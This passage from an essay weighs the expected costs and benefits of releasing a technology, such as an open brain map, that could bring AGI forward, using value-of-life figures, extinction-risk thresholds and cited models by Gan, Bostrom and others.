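If a life is worth $1 million, which is much less than American regulators assume, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A harm of $6.7 billion a month then corresponds to raising the chance of human extinction by less than one in a million. Someone who thinks that losing a month of preparation raises it by one in 10,000 should put the harm at $800 billion a month, and reject any release like the one in the example that would bring AI forward by more than about eleven minutes. The same standard would rule out nearly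 all research on how the brain learns, and a lot of mathematics and chip design.

Other people think *h* is negative, meaning faster AI is a benefit. About five million people die every month. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths, getting it a month sooner would be worth $5 trillion at the same price per life, which is six times the harm just calculated. If we count only people alive today, waiting a month would then save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. This assumes that AGI would immediately end all death, which is wildly optimistic. If it prevented one death in ten, the threshold would be one in 16,000.

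Some people argue that AIs might have worthwhile lives of their own, so a world in which they replaced us would still have some value. Even someone who finds this plausible can object to being replaced.

*h* is therefore the difference between two enormous numbers, both of them guesses. A modest change in either can reverse its sign.

Whether slowing AI reduces risk also depends on how people use the extra time. In Gan's model, AI carries state risk for every month that a capable model is in use and step risk with each increase in capability. Slowing down adds to the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so it lowers the total only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. Gan also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development can lower the total risk when standing still is also risky.

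Economic models don't settle whether to open-source the technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop an AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause human extinction when it arrived. In the main scenario, the planner goes ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The model assumes that extra wealth matters less as people get richer, so even 30% growth can't make up for more than a very small chance of extinction. If nobody can stop AI development, the planner would pay at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to remove the danger, even at the very low extinction risks that some AI experts estimate.

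In Bostrom's models of when to develop superintelligence, going ahead is often the better choice even at far higher risks. A developer who takes *h* from one of these models also adopts its assumptions about what makes a life go well and whose lives count.

Extreme harms are hard to weigh even for someone who has settled those moral questions. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a one-in-ten-million chance, but the decision in the example can depend on the difference. Multiplying such a small probability by a huge loss gives an answer that looks precise but may be mostly error. If several laboratories could release the same discovery, the one that guesses the lowest risk will publish first.

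The problem is smaller for a technology that also helps AI safety, because *h* then affects both sides. Suppose an open brain map brings AI forward by 0.03 months but also gives alignment researchers the equivalent of 0.05 months of extra preparation. If a month of their progress is worth about as much as a month's delay, the release makes AI safer overall, however much harm a month of acceleration does. Byrnes expects something like this from connectomics. Benson-Tilsen would doubt the 0.05 estimate, but they can at least argue about it using evidence from neuroscience. If a release has only medical benefits, its value stays at $300 million while the possible harm has no obvious limit.

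For a technology like that, a developer can look for a choice that turns out tolerably well over a wide range of values. On the figures in the table of choices, keeping the technology closed and refusing AI laboratories is worth $250 million whatever *h* is, because it does not speed up AI. Opening is worth $390 million if the harm is $2 billion a month and −$150 million if it is $20 billion. Compared with staying closed, opening therefore gains $140 million if the low figure is right and loses $400 million if the high one is. If those are the only two possibilities, the developer should be about 74% sure of the low figure before opening the technology. Someone who thinks faster AI is a benefit will need much less persuading to open it.

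Keeping the technology closed has this advantage only if the developer can stop AI laboratories from using it for as long as that matters, which is much easier to do with a tool than with an idea.
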